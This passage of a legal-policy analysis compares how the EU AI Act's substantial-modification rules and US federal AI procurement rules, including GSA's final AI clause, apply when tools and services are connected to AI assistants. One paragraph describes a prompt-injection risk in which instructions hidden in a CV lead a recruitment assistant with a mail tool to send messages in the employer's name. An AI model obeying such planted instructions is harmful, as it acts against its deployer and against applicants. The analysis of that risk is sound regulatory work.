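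Article 3(23) does not help here, because an ordinary assistant has never had a conformity assessment in which the provider could have foreseen the change. An authority therefore has to compare the new use directly with the high-risk categories. CERRE has asked the Commission for guidance on this problem, including cases where an agent enters a high-risk area without anyone deciding that it should.

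### What the original provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), when another party becomes the provider by any of the three routes, the company that first marketed the system stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". The software company remains the provider of the assistant that its other customers use. It must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider reasonably needs to comply with the Act.

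Since July 2026 the paragraph has named three kinds of help, which the original provider owes where they are relevant. For an employer that has added the mail tool, they would work roughly as follows:

- Technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance would include how the company tested the rankings and what it assumed about human review.
- Information about known limitations and failure modes would include, for instance, a tendency to confuse applicants with the same name, which matters more once rejections go out automatically.
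- Targeted technical access, including access for testing and validation, would let the employer run sample applications through the assistant and the mail tool together.

The original provider can avoid these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. For example, a vendor of a general assistant might forbid customers to use it for recruitment. This exception does not seem to apply to the software company, because its recruitment assistant is high-risk from the start and so cannot be changed into a high-risk system.

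CERRE notes that the Act does not say where the prohibition has to appear, or whether the vendor must also enforce it with technical safeguards. It also notes that the duty in Article 25(4) to make a written agreement with the provider has no similar exception, so a vendor that has forbidden high-risk use might still have to help a company that integrates its system into a high-risk product.

The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A new provider of a high-risk system generally has to register it in an EU database, but an employer that doesn't realise it has become a provider is unlikely to do so. Vendors that serve many customers through a programming interface may be unable to monitor what each customer builds. The software company and the employer could therefore each believe the other is responsible until an authority investigates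 or an applicant complains.

### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The drafters took the idea of substantial modification from existing EU product law, as Recital 128 acknowledges. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 notice on how to apply that law, treats a modified product as a new one if it meets three criteria, which CERRE sets out:

1. The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
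2. The change has created a different kind of hazard or raised the level of risk, judged by the EU law that covers the product.
3. Somebody makes the product available to others or, where the applicable law covers this, puts it into service.

The Blue Guide requires a change to create a new kind of hazard or increase risk before the modified product counts as new, whereas Article 3(23) of the AI Act requires only that the change affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. CERRE notes that the Act's definition doesn't distinguish between improvements and deteriorations, so a change could count even if it made the system safer. For example, a tool that checks the assistant's rankings for discrimination would reduce a risk, but adding it could still count because it would change how the system meets a requirement. Under the Blue Guide's criteria, adding the tool would probably not create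 a new product unless it introduced a hazard of its own.

Under the Blue Guide, a company does not have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. An employer that adds a mail tool could reuse the software company's tests of how the assistant reads CVs and focus its own assessment on what happens after the ranking. The Blue Guide also treats software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance with the applicable requirements. The guide is not binding, but the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, puts a similar definition of substantial modification into law.

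The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, defines "substantial modification" almost as the AI Act does. Under Article 3(30), a change made after a product goes on the market is substantial if it affects compliance with that law's essential requirements or modifies the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Draft guidance from the Commission applied this definition to software updates. According to CERRE, the test in the draft was whether an update brings new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Relevant factors included whether the update introduces new threat vectors (ways for an attacker to reach the product), enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

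These factors would produce fairly strict results if applied to AI tools. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV can at most distort the ranking before the employer connects the mail tool, but afterwards might cause the assistant to send messages in the employer's name, which is a new attack scenario. Web search is a new threat vector, even though it only reads, because it gives strangers a new way to place text in the model's input.

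The European Commission announced the final version of the guidance on 27 July, after CERRE's paper appeared (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, 2026). The guidance covers substantial modification among other topics, contains 67 practical examples in total, and is not binding. The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. The AI Act covers more than cybersecurity, and an update that makes the recruitment assistant less fair to older applicants may raise no security issue. CERRE therefore recommends borrowing the method for separating routine updates from substantial ones, but not the thresholds.

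### A retailer's hiring system

CERRE's main example combines several changes. A retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates against a defined set of skills for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department later reconfigures the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends whether they fit the position.

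The department has extended the purpose from recruitment to promotion, used kinds of data that the model was not trained or validated on, and added a function. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider. The video feature most resembles a connected tool. The same test would apply if the retailer obtained it from an outside service, because Article 3(23) refers to the effect of a change, not where the new software runs.

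CERRE then varies the facts so that only one thing changes, and leaves most of the answers open.

The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies without adding data or functions. The listed use would still be recruitment, and CERRE considers expansion within one listed use ambiguous. The wording of Article 3(23) somewhat supports treating the change as substantial, since the vendor assessed the system for entry-level jobs and the retailer would also rank candidates for management jobs with it.

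Or the department might retrain the model periodically on the latest twelve months of applications. This can slightly change how the system's performance differs between demographic groups, even though it looks like maintenance. A vendor that expects retraining can set limits on such changes in the first assessment, and retraining within those limits would then be a planned change.

The department might instead use an interface supplied by the vendor to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the risks. The interface is good evidence that the vendor foresaw the adjustment, at least within the range it allows. A button for adding connectors is weaker evidence that the vendor foresaw a particular connector, because a custom connector can lead to almost any service, while a scoring weight can only move within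 a fixed range.

In the last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. The vendor may need a new conformity assessment, but it remains the provider. The retailer doesn't become a provider because of an update it didn't make. It may still have a practical problem, since any tools it connected may behave differently with the new model.

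CERRE proposes that official guidance sort changes by the layer at which they occur:

| Layer | Examples of changes |
|---|---|
| AI model | Training on different data, changing the architecture, adding a new type of input such as video |
| System | Adding external tools or data sources, adding the software that lets a model work as an agent, revising the standing instructions |
| Safeguards | Reconfiguring filters, replacing other protections, moving a safety threshold |
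| Organisation | Changing who oversees the system, who monitors it after sale, or how provider and deployer divide control |

External tools appear at the system layer, but connecting one often changes other layers too. The employer that lets its assistant send rejections has added a tool and also removed the recruiter's review, which is an organisational change. If it had connected the mail tool but kept the review, the assistant would only have drafted letters, and the case for a substantial modification would be much weaker.

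The layers help a company find changes that might matter, but they don't determine which ones are substantial. To identify those, CERRE suggests asking whether a change adds functions that create new or greater risks, significantly alters how well the system does its job, or significantly alters properties such as bias, robustness and interpretability. It also recommends lists of changes that do and do not qualify. EU guidance on medical devices already has such lists for software, along with a decision flowchart.

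### Modified models follow a different test

A company that modifies a general-purpose model, rather than a system, may also become the provider of a new model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the AI Act does not specify which modifications have this effect, and the European Commission tried to fill the gap with guidelines in July 2025. Broadly, as CERRE summarises it, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is the computing used to train the modification, with a threshold of one third of that used for the original model.

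If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, a modification would need about 10²⁵ to reach the threshold. Connecting a tool requires no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Some companies train a model further so that it handles a particular tool better. That computing would count towards the threshold, but it would normally be a tiny fraction of the original amount. An employer could therefore connect a hundred tools without meeting the indicator. Tools extend what the system can do without changing the model's own capabilities.

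The resulting duties also differ. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the international law firm CMS, explains that a company that becomes the provider of a modified model has duties only for its modification, such as adding details of its new training data to the original documentation. By contrast, a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1) takes on the provider's duties for the entire system. CMS also gives the example of a company that integrates a model into a customer-facing chatbot without materially modifying the model.

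The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, says they will guide its enforcement. Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, the indicator gives companies a number they can estimate in advance. But it would be a poor test for those systems, because adding a mail tool, which requires no training, can affect applicants more than months of further training would.

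### How much change is enough

On a wide reading of Article 3(23), adding a tool that gives a high-risk system a new function or more autonomy is normally a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it. The article requires only that the change affect compliance. Recital 128 is looser and covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. If replacing the operating system can be enough, giving an assistant the power to reject people should be too. CERRE's examples of changes that may affect compliance include functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously.

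The wide reading also has a practical argument in its favour. The provider's tests and oversight measures relate to the combination it assessed. A system that made recommendations may need different supervision once it can act on them, and tests on a fixed set of CVs provide little evidence of how it will handle the open web. The original provider may not know about the added tool. If the party that connected it has no duty to assess the result, the system that applicants face may never be examined.

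The narrow reading rests on the fact that developers update software constantly. CERRE argues that providers and deployers might stop improving their systems if every update risked a new conformity assessment. A deployer has even more reason to hesitate than a provider, because it could also become responsible for a model and a design that it can't inspect. An employer might then leave out a tool that verifies applicants' qualifications and accept less accurate rankings. CERRE concludes that routine changes should generally fall outside the rule, and points out that providers have to monitor their systems after sale anyway. Its summary for policymakers, *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), recommends tying duties to meaningful changes in risk rather than minor technical adjustments. Companies that update their products often would benefit from that approach, including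 the technology firms that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, but the concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable.

Neither reading works well if it treats all tools alike. Taken literally, the wide reading would cover nearly every connector and leave almost nothing as maintenance. The technical documentation has to describe how the system interacts with outside software, so any new connection makes it incomplete. The narrow reading depends on the word "routine", which describes how often companies make a change, not how much harm it could do. Vendors now routinely add connectors, including some that can spend money.

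It seems more workable to ask whether the provider's evidence for each requirement would still hold with the tool connected. The evidence would mostly hold for the interview calendar, which affects neither the rankings nor the recruiters' review, but not for automatic rejections, because the evidence on human oversight depended on a recruiter reading the ranking first. This approach keeps to the wording of Article 3(23) and lets companies make harmless changes freely, but it requires them to know what the original evidence was, and deployers often do not.

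### Small changes and ways around the threshold

A series of changes can have the same effect as one large change, even if each looks minor compared with the version before it. An employer might first let the assistant read its mail, then draft replies, then send replies after a recruiter approves each one, and finally send standard rejections without approval.

CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether several updates, none of them substantial alone, have together become a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would create extra work. Arguably, the law already allows such a comparison, because Article 3(23) takes the initial conformity assessment as its starting point rather than the previous version of the system. But the definition refers to "a change", and a company could insist that each change be judged separately. An explicit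 rule would settle the matter, and would be particularly useful for connected tools, because their suppliers can alter them without anyone at the employer making a decision.

Companies might also choose their technical methods to stay below the threshold. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examine what they call avoision, conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, which would give companies a considerable incentive to avoid it.

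In one of their examples, a deployer can adapt a system by fine-tuning the model, which changes its parameters by training it further on new examples, or by prompt-tuning, which guides the model with text. Even if the two methods had the same effect, the deployer might choose prompt-tuning and argue that it had not changed the system enough to become its provider. A deployer that connects a tool could make a similar argument. For example, an employer that wants the assistant to copy its past hiring decisions could put them in a database for the assistant to search instead of training the model on them.

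Yew and colleagues present these strategies as hypotheses, supported by comparisons with other areas of law, and note that little such conduct had been documented under the AI Act when they wrote. The argument based on technical method should also fail for a high-risk system, because Article 3(23) depends on the effect of the change. If the database makes the rankings as biased as retraining would, it affects compliance just as much. The strategy is more likely to succeed under the guidelines for general-purpose models, because their main indicator measures training and the database requires none.

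Providers have an incentive to define their system's intended purpose narrowly. According to Yew and colleagues, doing so reduces their testing and makes a customer more likely to become the provider by going beyond that purpose. For example, a recruitment vendor could assess its assistant without any connectors, then add a button for connecting them without telling employers that using it could make them the provider. The employer could argue that the button shows the vendor foresaw the connections. To limit such conduct, Yew and colleagues recommend more detailed technical standards and suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments. An independent assessor could question the vendor's decision to test the assistant without connectors.

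The Commission has promised guidance on these questions. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), an official notice from January, announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues during the year. In June CERRE reported that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, in addition to the guidelines on high-risk classification that the Commission had already published in draft. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the guidelines on substantial modification. A recruitment vendor preparing for the high-risk duties that begin in December 2027 therefore has to rely on the definition, one recital and guidance written for other laws when choosing which connectors to assess.

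## US federal procurement: duties that follow the contract and the government's data

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act, but the federal government sets conditions for AI in its contracts. Suppose a contractor sells an AI assistant, built on another company's language model, to an agency that pays disaster grants, to help the agency's investigators find fraud. The assistant reads case files and sends an applicant's name and address to a commercial records service to check where the applicant lives. The contractor has a contract with the government, but the records company has only a subscription agreement with the contractor.

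Under the government's AI rules, any duty the records company has to protect the applicant's details must come through the contractor. The relevant texts are a statute that defines an AI system, White House memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and a contract clause that went through three versions in 2026.

### The definition in the Advancing American AI Act

Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022. Section 7223(4) defines an AI system as any "data system, software, application, tool, or utility" that operates wholly or partly using machine learning or other forms of AI. The definition applies whether the system exists mainly for AI or an AI capability is integrated into another system or an agency's business process. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor or a map navigation system.

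"Tool" in this definition means a piece of software. Language models rarely called outside services in 2022, so Congress probably didn't have connected tools in mind. The words "in whole or in part" matter more. Suppose the records service is an ordinary database except for a small machine-learning component that corrects misspelt names. The whole service is an AI system under the American definition because it operates partly using machine learning. The result under the EU AI Act is less certain. The European Commission's guidelines exclude database software that only sorts and filters by set criteria, and the records company could argue that its service does essentially that. A European authority might reply that one component that infers is enough to make the service an AI system.

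The American definition might even cover a connected database with no AI of its own. Once the assistant can read and update cases in the agency's twenty-year-old case-management software, someone has arguably integrated an AI capability into that software. On another reading, only the assistant uses AI, and the case software just responds to its requests. The Act doesn't settle which reading is correct. The EU definition offers less support for including the old software because it requires a system that infers how to generate outputs.

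For familiar products, the American definition of an AI system is narrower than the EU's. A map service that predicts journey times by machine learning could well be an AI system in the EU, but the American statute lists map navigation as an example of what it excludes. M-25-22, a White House memorandum on AI purchases, has a two-part test for this exclusion, which the law firm Jenner & Block discusses in *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). An agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public, rather than specialised or customised for government, and whether it has substantial functions apart from AI. A public map service would easily qualify for the exclusion, but a mapping tool built for fraud investigators probably would not.

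### What the White House memoranda require

The statute's definition creates no duties for vendors by itself. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, issued two memoranda that bind agencies and apply to vendors through contract terms.

M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, keep an inventory of their AI uses and take extra care with "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it. It must also monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and give people a way to contest decisions. If the agency based its refusals of disaster grants mainly on the fraud assistant's findings, it would have to test the assistant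 under realistic conditions, presumably including the records service. Unlike the EU AI Act, which makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for the main assessment, M-25-21 makes the agency responsible, although the agency needs the vendor's documents to carry it out.

M-25-22, which covers purchases, directs agencies to include contract terms on ownership and use of government data, and to prevent vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies should also avoid becoming dependent on one vendor, and should require notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components to a product they have bought. The notice requirement is the most relevant to connected tools, but it concerns AI features, so a vendor might not have to disclose adding an ordinary database. The law firm Bradley (2026) reads M-25-22 as directing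 all agencies to adopt requirements similar to those in the contract clause discussed below.

OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025. It carries out an executive order that requires any large language model an agency buys to follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning that it should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must obtain documents from vendors about how a model works and how people may use it. The memorandum focuses on what models produce and adds little on who is responsible for a connected service.

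### The March and June drafts of GSA's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that other federal agencies use to buy commercial products, so its AI clause (552.239-7001) can affect many of their purchases. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) lists the Federal Supply Schedule, GSA's large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, among the contracts that the June draft covers.

GSA released its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 as part of a routine update to Schedule contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that this bypassed the usual rulemaking procedure and left little time for comment. The draft took its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act. It defined a "Service Provider" as any entity that "directly or indirectly provides,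 operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract. A contractor that provided or used a Service Provider's AI system to perform the contract was responsible for that provider's compliance with the whole clause.

Under this draft, the records company could be a Service Provider solely because its service includes a component that corrects misspelt names. That component would make the service an AI system, and the contractor would then be responsible for the company. Without it, the company would not be a Service Provider, even though it would receive the same names and addresses and the risk of it leaking an applicant's address would be the same.

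Other requirements in the draft fitted connected tools badly. A contractor would have had to give thirty days' notice before adding a Service Provider or materially changing one. An agent that finds a service in a catalogue and enables it within the same conversation cannot wait thirty days, so the contractor would have had to switch that feature off or restrict it to services the government already knew about. The draft also prohibited foreign AI systems, including any AI components that non-US entities made or controlled. Strictly applied, that would have required the contractor to find out who trained the component that corrects names. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objects that main contractors usually cannot see or control the training data, design or development of AI that others supply.

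GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register on 17 June as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It invited comments until 3 August and held a public listening session on 14 July (Alston & Bird, 2026). The new draft covered large language models that process government data rather than AI systems in general. It excluded language models embedded in common commercial products and those whose functions were incidental to the main purpose of the purchase, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

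The June draft replaced the single Service Provider with four roles: LLM Developer, LLM System Operator, LLM System Integrator and LLM Service Provider. Each had its own flowdown clause. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), GSA based the roles on categories from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a company with several roles had to accept several clauses. The contractor had to exercise due diligence over these companies, which it could show by passing on the clauses or obtaining attestations, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It also had to report any noncompliance it knew of.

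The June draft had a clear role for a company that made, hosted or integrated the fraud assistant's language model, but not for the records company, which supplied addresses and did nothing to the model. If the records company had no role, the draft gave the contractor no flowdown clause to pass on to it. The draft therefore tied the duties more closely to language models but dealt less clearly with other services that receive data from them. Some of the earlier difficulty also remained. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that an AI supplier may have no contract with the government and may not even know that its product supports one.

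### What the final clause covers and requires

GSA issued the final text in late September 2026 in an updated version of its memorandum RGO-2026-01, effective 19 October. The final text removed the four roles. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, says the clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agentic system or similar product, if the language model is a material feature and Government Data goes into or comes out of it.

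The list includes agentic systems, so a vendor of an agent cannot avoid the clause by arguing that it sells a workflow product and only rents the model from somebody else. The list also includes document and productivity tools that use a language model. A word processor with a substantial AI writing assistant may therefore fall under the clause, even though the Advancing American AI Act gives a word processor as an example of something that is not an AI system.

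The clause generally doesn't cover AI tools that contractors use internally. If the fraud assistant's vendor uses a chatbot to draft its invoices, the clause doesn't apply to that chatbot. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, published by the government technology news site FedScoop, reports that this exclusion applies only if the contractor doesn't deliver the tools to the government or give it access to them. She adds that the contracting officer, who manages the contract, can specify otherwise.

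The contractor must use best efforts to conduct due diligence when it chooses and oversees subcontractors. This is lighter than the duty in the March draft, which made the contractor responsible for whatever a Service Provider did. American courts have not agreed on how much "best efforts" requires, but it does not normally require the contractor to guarantee a result. A contractor that checked a search company's data practices, obtained written commitments and kept a record would have a defence if the company later broke them. The contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause itself. It can show compliance through the flowdown terms it has agreed, attestations from subcontractors and a record of its checks.

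The final clause sets two notice periods. According to Wiley, the contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The March draft applied the 72-hour period to confirmed or suspected security incidents. Will describes a second period, of seven days, for material changes that materially increase bias in the outputs, weaken the system's safeguards, or make its outputs worse or less truthful.

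If the contractor learns that a company hosting the model has been training its own products on the agency's case files, that would very likely be a material violation, so the 72-hour period would apply. If the records company instead replaces its address data with older, less accurate data, nobody has misused government data, but the assistant's answers become less reliable. The seven-day notice could cover this if a change in a connected service counts as a change the contractor must report. The purpose of the notice suggests that it should, since a wrong address harms an applicant just as much whoever caused the error. But the contractor may not notice the change until investigators complain, because the records company can alter its data without touching the assistant.

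The contractor must also give the agency guidance, documentation and technical capability wherever compliance depends on how the agency configures and deploys the language model. For example, if the assistant has an optional web search tool that sends words from case files to an outside company, the contractor should explain this and provide a way to disable the search or restrict what it sends. A warning in the manual would probably not be enough, because the clause requires technical capability as well as documentation.

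If the contractor fails to meet its duties, the government's remedies come from the contract. Will reports that the government can suspend its use of the language model at any time. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order.

### When a query contains Government Data

The clause depends heavily on how it defines Government Data. The March draft defined it as Data Inputs, including prompts, documents and other material submitted on the government's behalf, and Data Outputs, including responses, logs and "any other output or action" that the system produced. Wiley reports that the final clause narrows Data Outputs to exclude technical information that the system generates, as well as underlying Background Data and third-party proprietary data. Background Data is intellectual property, such as a knowledge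 base, that existed before the contract or was developed independently of it.

The assistant's query to the records service is Government Data under almost any reading. It contains a name and an address from a case file, which the agency submitted, and it is also an output because the model generated it. The address in the records company's reply, however, is the company's own proprietary data, and under the exclusion the government does not acquire the company's database just because an assistant searched it. A report that the assistant writes from the reply is an output, but the underlying address in it still belongs to the records company.

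The records company also keeps a log of when each request arrived and from which account. With the applicant's name removed, a single entry reveals almost nothing, but a month of entries might show three hundred lookups in one county, and so reveal where the agency is investigating fraud. The final clause covers such information by defining a "Government Usage Context" as one or more records that exist because the government used the language model under the contract. To qualify, the records must also reveal how the government works, or support a material inference about its non-public activities, priorities or methods.

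This definition resembles a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement law at George Washington University. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) sets out three questions she suggested at the July listening session: whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether somebody could work that out even if no single record reveals it. The last question matters most for tools, since a supplier usually receives many short queries rather than whole documents.

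### Whether a tool supplier is a subcontractor

The final clause defines a subcontractor as any supplier, distributor, vendor or firm that furnishes supplies or services to the main contractor or another subcontractor in connection with the contract, and that also processes, transmits or handles Government Data. The records company seems to meet both conditions, because it sells the contractor lookups that the assistant uses to serve the agency, and the queries contain applicants' details.

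The records company could argue that the words "in connection with the contract" do not cover it. It may sell the contractor a general subscription that serves hundreds of customers, without knowing that one of them is a federal agency. A supplier of office electricity would have a good argument on these grounds, but the records company's is weaker because each query arises from the agency's use of the assistant and carries the agency's data.

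By Wiley's account, the contractor must pass the clause down only to subcontractors that help to design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model, and only if that model is part of the purchase and processes Government Data. These activities match categories in NIST's framework for AI risks, so some of the thinking behind the June roles remains even though GSA deleted the roles. The records company does none of this work because it only runs a database that a language model queries. On this reading, the clause need not flow down to the company, even if it is a subcontractor.

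In a shorter account, Will says that flowdown now applies only to subcontractors that handle government data, and does not mention the AI tasks. The two accounts are compatible if handling government data is necessary but not sufficient for flowdown. The table applies both conditions to four companies that might contribute to the fraud assistant.

| Company | Handles Government Data? | Does the listed AI work? | Must the clause flow down? |
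|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that runs the language model for the contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Records service with no language model | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Search service that summarises its results with its own language model | Yes | Yes, if that model is part of what the agency is buying | Probably |
| Publisher of a model that the contractor downloads and runs itself | No | Yes, it developed the model | No |

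The rule covers neither the records company nor the model's publisher. Excluding the publisher makes sense because it cannot leak an address it never receives. But the records company receives the address and could keep it, sell it or lose it. Since the rule is meant to protect government data, the case for covering this company seems stronger than the case for covering a firm that monitors the model's performance without keeping any case files.

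The contractor can't ignore the gap. According to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*, the March draft prohibited it from sending Government Data outside agreed premises or authorised services without written consent, and the June draft kept a similar rule but allowed transfers to cloud services with federal security approval. The final clause, as Will describes it, lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services access the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. An address lookup isn't obviously similar to hosting or maintenance. A careful contractor would therefore ask the contracting officer before adding the lookup, and would write deletion and confidentiality terms into its subscription even if the clause doesn't require it to pass them on.

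The contractor could also send the records service less data. The service may need the address but not the applicant's name. Or the contractor may be able to download the whole database and search it on its own servers, in which case the supplier would never see a query and would not handle Government Data.

Written terms are important because the records company has not signed the government's contract. Wiley reports that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including "click-wrap" terms accepted by pressing a button. That settles a conflict between the contractor's usual terms and the government's, but it cannot by itself bind the records company, which agreed only to its own terms with the contractor. If those terms let the records company keep every query for five years, the contractor may breach its duties even though the records company has done nothing wrong.

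### When the agency connects the tool

Suppose the contractor sells the fraud assistant without any address lookup, and the agency connects the records service through its existing account. The queries contain the same names, and the records company handles them the same way. But the company now furnishes its service to the agency, not to the contractor or another subcontractor, so it does not meet the definition of a subcontractor under the assistant's contract. The agency has to rely on its own agreement with the records company for protection.

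If the agency buys a connected service that contains a language model, such as a search product that writes summaries, the AI clause may apply separately to that purchase. The search company would then be a main contractor and owe its duties directly to the government. The AI clause would not apply to a plain records database, so the agency would depend on its other contract terms for data security.

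After the agency makes the connection, the assistant's contractor must still protect the data it holds and give the agency the guidance and controls needed to configure the assistant properly. GSA clearly expected agencies to make such connections, because the March draft gave the government a right to integrate the AI system with its own systems for any lawful purpose. It would make little sense to hold the contractor responsible for a records company that it neither chose nor pays. But if the contractor's software sent the records company the agency's whole case file when only the address was needed, the fault would lie in the contractor's product.

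Connecting a tool therefore changes much less here than it can under the EU AI Act, where it may make an employer the provider. An agency that connects a tool adds a supplier of its own, but nothing in the descriptions of GSA's clause indicates that the contractor's duties pass to the agency.

Catalogues of connectors make the distinction harder to apply. The contractor might list the records service in its catalogue, and an agency official might switch it on. The records company is supplying the contractor if the contractor pays for the lookups and includes them in its price, but it is supplying the agency if the official logs in with the agency's account and the agency gets the bill. Free services, and services that pay the contractor to be listed, fall between these cases. The definition of a subcontractor contains no test for them, so the two contracts should specify who is responsible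 before anyone switches the service on.

An agent may also find and use a service while it is running. The company behind that service might fit the words "any supplier" if the contractor's software sent it a request, but it would not have agreed to any terms, and the contractor would have done no due diligence on it. The contractor would therefore struggle to show best efforts in choosing that company. Unless the agency has asked for this kind of open access, a fixed list of permitted services is safer.

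### Open models and open connectors

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft objected to the June draft's treatment of open models. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the contractors that use it. Nvidia argued that such a publisher could not fulfil the flowdown duties, so the draft would exclude open models from government contracts. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, also called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026).

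GSA answered mainly through its definition of a subcontractor, which leaves out a publisher that never handles Government Data. It also defined three kinds of open AI:

- A fully open model has its architecture, parameters, code and datasets publicly available for inspection.
- An open-weight model has its parameters publicly available, but not the corresponding training code and data.
- An open-LLM component is part of a language model system under a free and open-source licence.

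The contractor does not have to pass on requirements about foreign origin, ownership or control for fully open models or open-LLM components, but open-weight models are not exempt. The distinction makes some sense because the government can inspect a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, while published parameters reveal much less about how a model came to behave as it does. The distinction matters less where a publisher receives no data, since the flowdown rules do not cover that publisher. The exemption also does not necessarily release the contractor from meeting the requirements itself.

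A volunteer's open-source connector between the assistant and the records service might count as an open-LLM component, although the definition seems to have been written for parts of the model's own software. Either way, the volunteer who publishes the code handles no queries and has no duties to the government. The records company behind the connector does not benefit from the volunteer's licence. The EU AI Act leads to the same result for a free connector to a closed service, but its open-source exemption excludes general-purpose models, while GSA's covers models that are open enough.

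### The arguments over following the data

During the summer, Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, made the most direct case for GSA's final approach: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A company can usually tell from its own records whether it receives government data, but it may have no way to find out whether a federal contractor has downloaded its model. The approach also largely avoids the question of where the AI system ends, because the test is whether a company receives the data, such as the applicant's address. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this approach, because it publishes open models and sells the chips that run them, but its point about data is sound.

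Attaching duties to the government's data puts the duty to protect that data on companies that can fulfil it, but it works less well for duties that have nothing to do with confidentiality. The final clause requires the contractor to use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the language model so that it gives accurate and objective answers. A contractor that downloads a model somebody else trained can change the instructions and filters, but it cannot easily correct what the model learned. The company that trained the model has the most influence over the accuracy of its answers, but it may have no duties at all if it never receives government data.

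Palantir, which sells data platforms that can run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how a third party's AI behaves. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, made a similar point in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that most contractors integrate or use language models rather than own them, and "can only be responsible for matters within their control", as quoted by Will. The coalition also found it unclear when a model "processes" government data.

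These objections are persuasive about a model's inner workings, but less so about the decision to use it. Palantir cannot retrain another company's model, but it can decide which models to offer and withdraw one that behaves badly. The fraud assistant's contractor cannot inspect the records company's servers at will, but it decides whether to connect the assistant to them and which details to send. The best-efforts standard fits this division of control fairly well, because it tests how the contractor chose and supervised a supplier rather than whether the supplier ever failed.

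Tillipman welcomed the clearer definition of sensitive usage data. She also described an unresolved tension between protecting government information and avoiding rules that damage products or deter vendors. With connected tools, a records company that would earn a few hundred dollars a year from the agency's lookups may refuse to change how it stores queries for all its customers. The contractor would then have to find another supplier, pay for a separate version or sell the assistant without the lookup function. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, acknowledged many improvements but said several parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

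Civil liberties groups were more concerned about the government's right to assess language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. The phrase is even vaguer when an assistant can search the web, because the assistant may repeat a political statement from a page that neither the contractor nor the model's maker wrote. The March draft would have let the government assess the system "as deployed and configured", which would include its attached tools. A contractor facing this test would want a record of which text came from which tool.

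### A deviation with rulemaking to follow

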